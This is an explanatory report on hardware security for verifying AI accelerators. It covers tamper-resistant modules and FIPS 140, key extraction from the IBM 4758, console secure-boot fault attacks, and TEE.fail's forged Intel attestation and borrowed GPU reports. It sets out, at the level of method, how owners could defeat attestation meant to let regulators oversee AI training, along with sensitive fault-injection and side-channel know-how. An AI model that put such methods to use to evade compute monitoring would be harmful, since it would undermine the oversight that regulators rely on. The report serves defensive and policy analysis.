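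False alarms turned out to be the harder problem. A cold warehouse or a badly handled battery change could erase the keys of a card that nobody had attacked. Smith and Weingart designed a procedure for reviving such cards but called the underlying problem "basically unsolvable". An erased card has no secret left to distinguish it from a modified copy, and an attacker can study every part of a blank card to build a copy that looks the same. The product's support team decided not to offer revival.

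A verifier also has to trust the factory, since the factory could certify a fake card. Smith and Weingart suggested that a suspicious customer could open a sample of cards and examine the circuits and code. The customer could then have the remaining cards generate new keys after delivery, each certified with the card's old key.

### What FIPS 140 level 4 requires

Few buyers can test an enclosure like this themselves. They rely on FIPS 140, a US government standard under which independent laboratories test security modules and the US and Canadian governments review the results. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe its four levels as they stood when IBM applied:

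- **Level 1** requires some assurance about the design but no physical security.
- **Level 2** adds basic physical and software security and some limits on how the module handles secrets.
- **Level 3** requires substantial physical security, tighter limits on secrets and a review of the software documentation.
- **Level 4** requires the module to resist any physical attack that the laboratory attempts. The maker must also supply a mathematical model of the software and a formal proof that it is secure within that model.

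Evaluators test a module against several criteria, and its overall level is the lowest it achieves on any of them. The 4758 received the first level 4 certificate. IBM's documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages, and the formal work on the software alone was longer than two doctoral theses. Working out how to make the enclosure on a production line was at least as complex as designing it.

The hardest question was how large a hole an attacker could make without triggering the sensors. Read literally, level 4 allows no undetected hole of any size, a requirement no laboratory could test. IBM, the laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) eventually agreed on a specification based on the best penetration tools then available. A level 4 certificate is therefore evidence that a device resists the tools and skills of a particular time, and a state laboratory may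 have better ones.

The current version, FIPS 140-3, keeps the four levels and adds tests for non-invasive attacks at the higher ones, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with level 4 certificates, made by IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. But NIST (2019) scheduled all remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list on 22 September 2026. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for the IBM 4770, and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*, for its predecessor, both list level 4 under FIPS 140-2 and an expiry date of 21 September.

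Replacements are awaiting validation under FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 includes two versions of the IBM 4770 and a module from the German company Utimaco. The list does not give the level each maker is seeking, though Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* describes the company's CSe series as designed for level 4 physical protection.

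The status of Private Machines' Enforcer R2 is less clear. It was listed as under test in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, but at the end of November it was missing from both the in-process list and NIST's *IUT list* of modules under test. It may have passed, dropped out or become one of the ten entries that the two lists count but do not name. The expiry matters to US government buyers because they can now accept only FIPS 140-3, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. It matters much less to a verifier worried about physical attack, since the cards are as hard to open as they were in August.

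### Extracting keys through permitted commands

In 2001 Clayton and Bond, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, extracted keys from a 4758 without touching its enclosure. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes their attack on the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the program that IBM supplied for banks to run on the card. The CCA accepts a fixed set of commands, such as those to generate a key or export one in encrypted form to another bank. Its rules are supposed to prevent any one person from learning a valuable key.

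When two banks need to share a key, they split it into three parts, and three security officers each enter one. The card combines the parts with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. With four-bit parts 1010, 0110 and 0001, the key is 1101. If the third officer enters 0011 instead, the key becomes 1111. The officer knows that the two keys differ only in the third bit, without knowing either key.

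One dishonest officer could use this to create thousands of unknown keys with known differences between them, so that finding any one would reveal the rest. The keys used DES, an old cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. Clayton and Bond programmed a $995 circuit board to test 33 million keys a second, at which rate trying them all would take about 69 years. With 16,384 related keys to look for, the average wait for a match was

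*69 years / 16,384 ≈ 37 hours*

Actual searches took between 5 and 37 hours, and the attack needed two of them. The CCA also let users recombine the halves of longer keys. Clayton and Bond used this to make the card export its valuable keys encrypted under a key they could later work out.

To extract the key a bank uses to calculate customers' PINs, the University of Cambridge researchers needed a single officer's permission to combine key parts and one 10-minute session with the IBM 4758 card. Their own summary, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, gives the time as about 20 minutes. A criminal with that key and a list of account numbers could make cards that worked in cash machines anywhere in the country.

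The flaws were in the specification of the CCA, so every 4758 running that version had them. IBM released a corrected version in February 2002. It prevented one person from both entering key parts and checking the finished key, but banks that wanted the upgrade for other reasons could switch the fixes off. Anyone checking a card remotely would therefore have needed to know its settings as well as its software version.

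The certification did not necessarily cover the banking program. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*, for a later model of the 4758 rated level 3 overall, lists only the two lowest software layers as the validated module. Clayton and Bond exported the CCA's keys without touching the device key behind the hardware locks. During the attack, the card could still have proved that it was genuine, unopened and running IBM's software.

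A hostile owner would be in a stronger position than Clayton and Bond's dishonest officer. Splitting authority among three officers protects a bank from one of them, but it doesn't protect an outside verifier if all three work for the adversary. The University of Cambridge points out that even if the CCA had no flaw, someone with enough permissions could extract its keys through its ordinary commands. A module that must keep a secret from its owner therefore can't have any command, or sequence of commands, that reveals the secret to someone with every permission the owner can grant.

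### Enclosures that generate their own key

The 4758's battery was a weakness as well as a safeguard, because the card needed power from the day it left the factory and lost its keys if the power failed. A newer type of enclosure avoids the need for a battery by using a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), a measurement of random manufacturing differences that serves as an identity or a key. Vincent Immler and colleagues described an envelope of this kind in 2018.

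Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall and measuring its electrical properties. Tiny variations in the material give each wall different readings. At the factory, the device measures its wall, derives a key from the readings and encrypts its secrets with that key. It then discards the key. At each start-up it measures the wall again and recreates the key. Drilling through the wall changes the readings, so the device derives the wrong key and cannot decrypt its secrets.

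This works without a battery because the key does not exist while the power is off. An attacker who opens an unpowered module finds only encrypted data and a damaged wall. The module also does not need to detect the attack as it happens, so it can be stored for years without power.

Readings drift with temperature and age, so the device has to correct small errors before it derives the key. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wall gives 200 bits, normal drift changes up to 10 of them, and the device can correct up to 15. A hole that changes 40 bits destroys the key, but one that changes only 4 may go unnoticed. If the designer lets the device correct more errors so that fewer units fail in hot rooms, an attacker can make a larger hole without destroying the key.

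A PUF wall gives less protection to a running device, because the key is then in memory. Petrie and Aarne note that measuring the wall may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. A module that must resist attack while running would need both the wall and active sensors, though the server could power the sensors.

### Why the modules have lasted, and what an accelerator lacks

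Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, although they are unsure how well these would withstand an attack by a state. Both companies publish little about their protections. The modules still have a better record than most TPMs, partly because of the conditions in which they operate.

Size is one obstacle to protecting an AI accelerator the way IBM protected its security module. IBM could wrap the whole computer in mesh because it fitted on a card, and could embed it in resin because its 486 processor gave off little heat. A wrapping that blocked a drill could also block an accelerator's cooling.

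The 4758 also exchanged very little data with its server, at most about 133 megabytes a second, so a thin cable between the folds was enough. Petrie and Aarne give 100 gigabytes a second, about 750 times as much, for a current network controller, the part that links an accelerator to other machines. At that rate, an enclosure would need correspondingly larger openings for the wiring.

If a 4758 fails or erases itself by mistake, the bank discards it rather than repairing it, and loads the keys into another. An accelerator is too expensive to discard so readily, and its owner will want to repair it.

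The most important difference for a verifier is that a bank wants its modules to keep their secrets. It therefore audits its staff and makes them take holidays so that a colleague might notice a fraud while they are away. A criminal can buy a module and practise on it, but that module holds none of the bank's keys. Smith and Weingart planned for a hostile owner, but two decades of use by banks have mostly tested the card against dishonest employees. Postage meters would be a closer comparison, because their holders gain directly by cheating.

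Erasure also protects less in an accelerator. A thief who steals a bank module wants its keys, so the module is useless to him once they are erased. An accelerator without its device key can no longer sign reports, but its arithmetic circuits still work. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware, so that losing the key would disable it. But they point out that an attacker with one usable copy of that firmware could restore every such accelerator, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

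## Game consoles and fault attacks on secure boot

Many buyers of a games console would be glad to see its security fail, unlike banks, which want their security modules to keep secrets. Console makers often sell the machine below cost and recover the loss on games, so they build it to run only software they have signed. An owner who gets around this can play copied games, cheat online or turn a subsidised console into an ordinary computer. Makers therefore have to protect the start-up signature checks and the keys behind them from millions of hostile owners. They have usually designed each console in response to the most recent successful attack.

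### From a tapped bus to a reset pulse

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, kept its earliest start-up code in a hidden block inside a support chip, while an ordinary memory chip held a decoy block. At each start-up, the hidden code, which included a secret key, crossed a fast bus to the processor unencrypted. The designers were in effect relying on the bus being too fast to tap. In 2002 a graduate student at MIT recorded the traffic with simple custom hardware. All Xboxes of that version shared the key, so anyone who had it could prepare start-up code that those consoles would accept. Owners then only had to fit a modchip, a small added circuit that typically cost about $50.

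Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* attributes part of the system's failure to Microsoft's use of a single mechanism to block Linux, unlicensed software and copied games. This left fewer points to attack but gave three groups of attackers a common target. Pirates could benefit from the work of Linux enthusiasts who had no interest in piracy. An accelerator that used one mechanism to enforce export controls, usage limits and commercial licences would likewise give opponents of each a common target.

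The Xbox 360, released in 2005, kept its first boot code and keys inside the processor and encrypted sensitive parts of its memory. Owners who wanted to play copied discs reprogrammed the DVD drive to report a copy as an original, which required no attack on the processor. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, argue that errors in architecture and implementation were the root causes of famous circuit-board attacks such as modchips, and that research on detecting altered boards tends to overlook this. The 360 fits their argument because it relied on reports from a drive that the owner could reprogram.

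In 2011 two hobbyists known as GliGli and Tiros defeated the processor's own checks with the *reset glitch*. They slowed the processor and sent it a reset pulse too short to restart it. The pulse disrupted the processor's comparison of the next piece of code's hash with the expected value, so the processor continued as if the two matched. About one attempt in four succeeded. A modchip repeated the attempt automatically until the console started, which took at most a few minutes.

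### Why a momentary fault can defeat a signature check

Signals in a chip pass through chains of transistors and have to settle before the next clock tick. When the voltage drops, the transistors switch more slowly, and the chip may store a value that has not settled. The processor may then skip or misread an instruction, as TechSpot explains, and a nanosecond's difference in timing can turn a successful bypass into a crash.

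At the end of a signature check, the processor compares two values and, if they differ, jumps to code that halts the machine. If a fault makes the processor skip that jump, it runs the unsigned code. The attacker therefore doesn't need to forge a digital signature, which is practically impossible.

The owner can also retry as often as necessary, since a failed attempt usually just means restarting the device. If a fault succeeds 1 per cent of the time and each attempt takes one second, the attack takes 100 seconds on average. If the chip repeats the check later and the owner has to fault both checks, the chance of success falls to 1 in 10,000 and the average time rises to nearly three hours.

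Random delays make the right moment harder to find. If each check can happen at any of 100 equally likely moments, a fault aimed at one moment succeeds 0.01 per cent of the time. Hitting both checks then takes 100 million attempts on average, or more than three years. The delays help only if the attacker can't tell when a check is happening. If the chip's power use reveals the moment, the attacker can wait for it, and the average falls back to three hours.

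Designers can also add fault detectors, circuits that stop the chip when they sense a disturbance. A detector that only restarts the chip lets the attacker try again. One that permanently disables the chip after several alarms would stop most attackers, but false alarms would then be a problem, as they were for IBM's 4758. The simplest defence is to run less code before the check, which leaves fewer instructions to disturb and fewer mistakes to exploit.

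### Read-only code that nobody can correct

In April 2018, two groups of hackers published a flaw in the read-only start-up code of the Nvidia Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch, which was released in 2017. The flaw made fault attacks unnecessary. The start-up code included a recovery mode that let a computer load software over USB. The computer specified how much data the chip should send back, and the code didn't check this length properly. An excessive length made the chip overwrite the memory that recorded which instruction to return to, which gave the attacker control before any signature check. Nintendo had already sold about 15 million consoles, all with the same flaw.

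Nintendo couldn't fix existing consoles with an update because the contents of read-only memory are part of the chip's physical structure. Makers choose this type of memory so that an owner cannot replace the code, but it also prevents them from correcting it. Changes to later software don't help, because the attacker's code runs first and can alter whatever follows. Nvidia had provided fuses for small corrections to the read-only code, but they could be set only at the factory. Nintendo used corrected chips in new consoles. For the old ones, it could only ban those it caught from its online services, using each console's unique certificate, and banned consoles still worked offline as before.

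Phones have the same weakness. Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, reports another USB flaw in read-only start-up code. It was found when the A12, the older of the two chips, was almost eight years old.

A console maker can respond to a jailbreak much more easily when the flawed code is rewritable, as with Sony's PlayStation 5. *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) reports that a jailbreak that appeared in September 2026 worked on firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60 and let owners play games without paying. Sony released an update meant to stop it, and owners who refused the update lost access to online features. They had a strong incentive to update, because Grand Theft Auto VI was due for release and players could buy it only through Sony's online store.

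A regulator could have Nvidia issue a firmware update for such a flaw, but it has nothing comparable to withhold from owners who refuse to install it. They can keep training models on their GPUs without contacting anyone. The regulator could reject reports from GPUs running the old firmware, but that would matter only to a covert adversary, not an overt one.

### The Xbox One's threat model

Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen (2019), an engineer who worked on the console's security, explains that Microsoft designed a custom chip with AMD and treated all data from the flash memory, the hard drive and even the main memory as untrustworthy. Owners could tap, replace or imitate these parts, as they had done with the first Xbox's bus and the 360's disc drive.

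3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a talk Chen gave that year, adds the designers' economic reasoning. They assumed that an attacker could reach every pin of the processor but would not edit its circuits, because the circuits' features were too small to make this economic. Their threat model also excluded attackers willing to spend thousands of dollars on the chip industry's analysis tools. They wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600.

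The processor made its most sensitive keys available only during the stage of start-up that needed them. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes how Microsoft also protected each layer of software separately and changed the keys between versions, so that an attacker who broke one version couldn't decrypt or run the next. The read-only start-up code was the only critical part that Microsoft couldn't replace after a break.

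Chen said in 2019 that nobody had cracked the console to enable piracy or cheating. He said the same of Sony's PlayStation 4, although by then people were playing copied games on PlayStation 4s with old firmware. According to 3mdeb's account, Chen also described researchers who bought several Xboxes, stripped the chips layer by layer and "successfully" broke the protections. Both statements can be true if the researchers' work never led to piracy.

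The Xbox One may have lasted partly because hobbyists with no interest in piracy had less reason to attack it. From 2016, Microsoft let owners switch an ordinary console into a developer mode and run their own programs, which addressed much of Steil's complaint about the first Xbox.

### How two faults broke the Xbox One

In March 2026, a little over 12 years after the Xbox One's release, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated Bliss, a voltage fault attack on the console's read-only start-up code. According to a report quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026), the Xbox 360's reset glitch was not possible on the Xbox One, so Gaasedelen briefly collapsed the processor's supply voltage instead.

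The target had only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Microsoft had disabled the debugging connections and added random delays, and the code detected errors in the instructions it fetched. Gaasedelen worked out what the chip was doing from its power use, its reads of flash memory and other outside signals, and used these as reference points for timing the faults.

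The attack needs two faults in one start-up. The first makes the processor skip the code that switches on memory protection. The second disturbs the copying of the attacker's data, so that the processor jumps into that data and runs it as a program. Each fault succeeds about 1 per cent of the time, and both succeed together about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing took millions of attempts.

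Bliss takes control before the processor checks any signature or derives any keys, so it never reaches the checks on the two signatures that Microsoft required for the next piece of code. Designers who protect only the final comparison may leave an easier target earlier in the program, which in this case was a routine that copied data.

Gaasedelen could then run his own code at every level of the console and decrypt its firmware. Others can study the decrypted firmware without repeating the attack, but anyone who wants to run unsigned software must modify their own console. The break affects only the original 2013 hardware. Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM* lists the later Xbox One S and One X as unaffected. Slides from Weston (2018), *Hardening With Hardware*, show that Microsoft had advertised glitch protection in the One X.

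Microsoft can't fix the 2013 consoles, but it has little left to lose on them. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the attack impractical for widespread use, though TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will automate it in a modchip.

### Fault attacks on other chips

Nvidia's Tegra X2, the successor to the chip in the Switch, went into Tesla's driver-assistance computers and Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. In 2021, Otto Bittner and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin broke its secure boot with voltage faults. Nvidia had left a hidden bootloader in the chip for factory testing and disabled it by blowing fuses before sale. A fault at the right moment made the chip behave as if the fuses were intact. The researchers gained the highest privileges, read out the start-up code and extracted keys that protected later stages. Because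 the fault changed which code the chip ran, a perfect signature check elsewhere would not have prevented the attack.

In the same year Robert Buhren and colleagues, also in Berlin, attacked the secure processor in AMD's server chips, which signs the attestation reports that cloud customers rely on. They used voltage faults to run their own code on this processor in all three chip generations then on sale that supported AMD's encrypted virtual machines. They extracted the keys that the reports depend on and could then sign false reports from another computer. AMD ties its newer keys to the firmware version, so an update should give a chip new keys, but the researchers could calculate the keys for any version.

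Each AMD chip has its own key, but a cloud customer usually wants to know only that some genuine AMD chip is running the program. An attacker with one stolen key can therefore deceive many customers. A regulator with a list of individual chips would be harder to fool, because one chip would appear to be doing an implausible amount of work.

Fault research on GPUs has so far dealt more with memory than with start-up. Chris Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto showed in 2025 that a program could flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A single flipped bit could ruin an AI model's accuracy. They found no flips in the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports newer research in which attacks on the hardware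 under major AI models made chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. In both cases the likely victims are the model's operator and its users. A regulator would learn more if people with an owner's time and access publicly tried to break an H100's start-up checks with voltage faults.

### Open challenges as a test

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, arranged a test of this kind for its RP2350, a chip that sells for about a dollar. The chip has fault detectors and extra hardware for repeating checks. In August 2024 the company published the chip's design in unusual detail and offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from its one-time-programmable memory. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

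Four entrants succeeded, and Raspberry Pi paid each of them the full $20,000. A security firm hired by the company found a fifth attack. Most attacks induced faults. Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and aimed a brief laser pulse at the back of the chip, which disturbed the signature check without triggering the detectors. Another team used an ion beam to read the stored bits directly. Raspberry Pi released a revised chip in 2025 that addressed the fault attacks. The ion-beam method exploits the physical form of the stored bits, so changes to the start-up code could not prevent it.

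The company learned more in five months than it could have from years without a reported break. If nobody had won, it would have learned only that the people attracted by $20,000 had failed or had chosen not to say they had succeeded. Discoveries can stay private for a long time, as one did with the PlayStation 5. *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that a hacker known as TheFlow found a flaw in the console's hypervisor, the software that supervises its operating system. He kept it from Sony so that players could buy Grand Theft Auto VI before an update fixed the flaw. Two others found the same flaw independently. One of them, known as Jordy, reported it, and Sony paid him $50,000 (CriticalPixel, *Sony Pays $50,000 for PS5 Hypervisor Bug, Homebrew Fumes*, 2026).

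A state that could unlock its accelerators would have far more reason than TheFlow to keep the method secret. A challenge for accelerators would also need a larger budget, because entrants can ruin dozens of one-dollar chips while practising, but a single $30,000 GPU costs more than Raspberry Pi's prize. The organiser would have to supply the GPUs and offer a prize larger than the attack's value to a smuggler.

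### AI systems that find firmware flaws

Jordy found the hypervisor flaw with AI tools. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped someone jailbreak Nintendo's newest console.

AI has become much better at this work in less than two years. In early 2025 Microsoft reported finding 20 flaws in three open-source bootloaders with its Security Copilot assistant, conventional tools and manual review. Of the five problems Copilot first listed as pressing, three were false alarms, one was an unexploitable flaw and one was a real vulnerability. Microsoft estimated that the assistant saved about a week of work.

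In 2026 two AI systems separately found a critical flaw that people had missed for 18 years in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use in the firmware that starts a computer. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a review system built on Google's Gemini models found it in May, and that an unreleased Anthropic model found it in September, working from the code alone. An attacker who can reach a machine while it boots over a network can use the flaw to run code before the operating system loads. Google's engineers used it in a laboratory to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot still switched on.

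Servers often start up over a network, and a hostile owner controls that network, so the owner of ten thousand vulnerable servers could attack them all without opening any of them. In this case the code can be rewritten and a fix exists, but manufacturers are still adding it to their firmware one model at a time.

AI can also help the maker if it is used before manufacture. A few tens of kilobytes of start-up code is short enough for AI systems and people to check line by line, and perhaps to prove correct. Chips already in data centres are more exposed, because their makers finished the read-only code before these tools existed, and owners can search it for flaws with every new model. Code review also helps less against attacks like Bliss, which made correct instructions fail.

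### Should an attack only have to cost more than it yields?

Chen's $600 standard means keeping *c* above *v* in the cost model from the first section, with *v* as the price of the games an owner would otherwise buy. The Xbox One did very well by this measure, because Microsoft kept cheap modchips from reaching ordinary players while the console was on sale. Meeting the standard did not require stopping the most skilled attacker in the world.

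The standard suits piracy because a pirated game is worth about the same to every player, and one person can't play on many consoles at once. Players also value convenience. At one attempt a second, a Bliss attack would take nearly three hours on average each time the console started, and few people would wait that long to avoid paying for a game.

The same delay would hardly matter in a data centre, where an accelerator that restarted once a month would lose about 0.4 per cent of its working time. If the first successful attack let the owner copy the device key, as Buhren and colleagues did with AMD's chips, the delay would occur only once. A large owner can also employ technicians to modify the boards.

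The gain is larger as well. A $30,000 GPU costs 50 times as much as Chen's ten games, and a government that cannot buy GPUs legally may value them at more than their price. Some people already have a new reason to break consoles, which is to use their computing power. *Jailbroken PS5s Can Run Their Own AI Models Now* (Parreno, 2026) describes a PlayStation 5 running a language model with 27 billion parameters at 20 tokens (word fragments) a second. Parreno thinks AI companies might want to jailbreak consoles to run models. That seems unlikely for serious training, but the value of a jailbroken console no longer depends on how many games its owner would buy.

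The time scale is more encouraging for a regulator, because accelerators become obsolete faster than consoles, and a design that resisted attack for 12 years would protect them for their whole useful life. But Gaasedelen broke the 2013 Xbox as an individual researcher, long after it had stopped being commercially important, whereas a state laboratory would start work as soon as the first accelerators arrived.

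## TEE.fail and the attestation of servers and GPUs

An owner may not need a state laboratory to defeat attestation. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik LLC published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments in current Intel and AMD servers. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between an Intel server's processor and its memory and worked out the key that the server's signed reports depended on. They could then sign false reports that passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. They also got a cloud platform to accept another computer's GPU as their own.

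### How a server and its GPU attest together

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one server can run many of them. A *confidential virtual machine* runs inside a TEE, so the processor encrypts its memory and keeps out the server's operating system and hypervisor. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program, called an *enclave*, instead of a whole virtual machine.

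On an Intel server, the chain of signatures works as follows:

1. Each server has a *provisioning certification key*, for which Intel issues a certificate. This is the server's device key.
2. A small Intel program, running in an SGX enclave, uses this key to certify a second key, the attestation key.
3. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor measures its software. The virtual machine can later request a report of these measurements. The report has a free field that the virtual machine's own software fills in, for example with a verifier's nonce.
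4. Another Intel enclave signs the report with the attestation key. The signed report is called a quote, as with a TPM.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to Intel's root, checks Intel's revocation lists and looks up whether the processor's firmware is current. The best result is "UpToDate".

The GPU has its own chain, which starts with the key in its fuses and ends with a signed list of firmware measurements. Nvidia's 2023 white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* says the company destroys all its copies of each private key during manufacturing. A thief who broke into Nvidia's records should therefore find only public keys.

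Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU's protected mode needs a confidential virtual machine, which holds the driver and the customer's data and runs the program that checks the GPU's report. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that protect the traffic between them. A remote customer therefore relies on Intel's quote as evidence that the virtual machine is running software that has not been tampered with, and on that software to check the GPU. If an attacker takes over the virtual machine, the GPU's protection fails as well.

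Both chains end with a manufacturer. The security firm CENSUS tested TDX with H100s on Google Cloud and found that the main attestation steps worked as expected but depended on firmware that outsiders could not verify. A treaty body would face the same problem if some of its members did not trust American chip companies.

### What the vendors say about physical attacks

In a statement on memory attacks, Intel (2025) wrote that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It noted that it had published these limits in 2021. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope" for SEV-SNP.

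Nvidia's position is more ambitious. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but list protection against basic ones as a goal. They want to ensure that interposers on PCIe, the bus between processor and GPU, and on the memory bus "cannot leak data or code". But they leave encrypting the server's main memory to the processor makers. Nvidia's goal therefore covers a bus that only Intel and AMD can protect, and both exclude attacks on it. A buyer who read only Nvidia's paper could reasonably expect the whole system to withstand TEE.fail.

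The GPU's own memory sits inside the same package as the processor, where there is no socket for an interposer. NVIDIA therefore leaves this memory unencrypted, so an attacker who managed to open the package and tap the wiring could read the data.

### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

Intel's earlier SGX, on personal computers, changed the encryption every time the processor wrote to memory and also detected tampering. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the discoverers' summary of the attack, explains that Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

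To vary the encryption, the processor needs a counter for each block of memory. It must also stop an attacker from restoring an old counter along with the old data, usually with a tree of checks whose top stays inside the chip. Memory moves in blocks of 64 bytes, so 512 megabytes contain about 8 million blocks and a terabyte about 17 billion. If each check covers eight items on the level below, a simple tree needs 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. In the worst case, the processor must read one extra item per level each time it fetches data. If each block also needs 16 bytes for its counter and check value, a terabyte of data needs another 256 gigabytes of memory.

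Server processors use a simpler method without counters, in which the encrypted data, or *ciphertext*, depends on only three things:

*ciphertext = E(key, address, data)*

The key stays the same while the virtual machine runs, so whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address, it sends the same ciphertext across the bus. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this *deterministic* encryption as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM.

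Suppose a program stores a secret digit at a fixed address, and an attacker has already recorded the ciphertext for each digit from 0 to 9 written there. When the program writes the secret digit, the attacker can identify it by matching its ciphertext to one of those ten, without breaking the cipher or learning the key. The attack would fail if the encryption changed with every write.

Nvidia avoided this problem on the link to its GPUs by combining the key with a number that changes for every message. Nertney and Mandakolathur call it "unacceptable" for repeated messages to produce the same encrypted data, because an attacker could learn from the repetition. Confidential data is therefore better protected on its way to the GPU than in the server's memory.

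### From the memory bus to a signing key

Researchers had known for years that someone could listen to the memory bus, but the equipment seemed expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used an interposer to track which memory addresses an enclave accessed (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an estimate that the equipment cost about $170,000. Their own setup cost less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment and ordinary hobbyists' tools.

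TEE.fail used cheap equipment that could watch only one memory channel, in a server that needs at least eight memory modules for TDX. The researchers also controlled the operating system, which decides where in memory a program's data goes. They used it to place the data they wanted on the channel they could see and to control when the enclave ran. An outsider with an interposer would also have to take over the operating system, but an owner already controls both the hardware and the operating system.

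The researchers mainly targeted the Intel enclave that uses the provisioning certification key. For each signature, the signing program chooses a secret one-time number, *k*. To save time, it prepares a table of known values, then looks up one entry for every few bits of *k*. The researchers recovered *k* a few bits at a time by recording the ciphertexts of the table's entries and matching them with the ciphertexts of the values the program looked up.

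One signature was enough, because *k* and the signature together determine the private key. In this type of signature, *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the message, and *r* and *s* are the two published parts of the signature:

*s = (h + r·d) / k*, and therefore *d = (s·k − h) / r*

With the small numbers *h* = 10, *r* = 8, *s* = 7 and *k* = 6, the private key is (42 − 10) / 8 = 4. Real signatures use the same formula, but with remainders after division by a very large number.

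With the provisioning certification key, the team could certify attestation keys they had made outside any Intel enclave, then sign anything with them on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements. The quote still received the status "UpToDate", which indicates that the firmware is current but does not show whether anyone has copied the key.

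As with the AMD keys extracted in 2021, an attacker with one stolen Intel key can deceive every verifier who accepts any genuine server. Some systems are weaker still, such as the blockchain network Secret, which gives every participating computer the same master key inside an SGX enclave. Chuang and colleagues took a node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. They did this without using Intel's attestation key, so better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented the attack.

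On AMD's newest servers, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the feature does not hide it from an interposer. The team did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how other researchers used only software to extract the seed of that key from an older generation, EPYC Milan, so the owner of a thousand such servers could repeat the attack without opening any of them.

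### A genuine report from another machine's GPU

The GPU part of TEE.fail used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own GPU's. With this report and a forged quote, they passed the checks of two applications, including a language model interface, while running the work with no TEE protection. A customer would have sent confidential data to a machine whose owner could read all of it.

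The GPU's report was accurate and came from a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware in protected mode. A nonce does not prevent an attacker from borrowing a report this way, because the attacker can forward the nonce to the GPU.

The GPU's attestation report does not show which server the GPU is connected to. Normally the software in the confidential virtual machine establishes this, since it has checked a particular GPU and set up an encrypted session with it. But the remote customer relies on Intel's quote to know that this software is running. Once the attacker could forge the quote, the customer had no proof that the GPU was connected to the host.

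*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a tighter arrangement, in which the host puts the GPU's report into the free field of the TDX quote, so that one signature covers both. This prevents anyone from swapping the GPU report after an honest virtual machine has requested the quote. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can still sign a quote containing any GPU's report.

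TEE.fail did not extract the GPU's fused key or alter its firmware, so a regulator who only wants to know which firmware a particular GPU runs can rely on the GPU's report as much as before, provided the regulator checks which GPU produced it.

The damage is much greater if the regulator wants to know what the GPUs are being used for. The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration, while the training program and its logs are on the host. An owner with the host's key could run one program and sign a quote for another.

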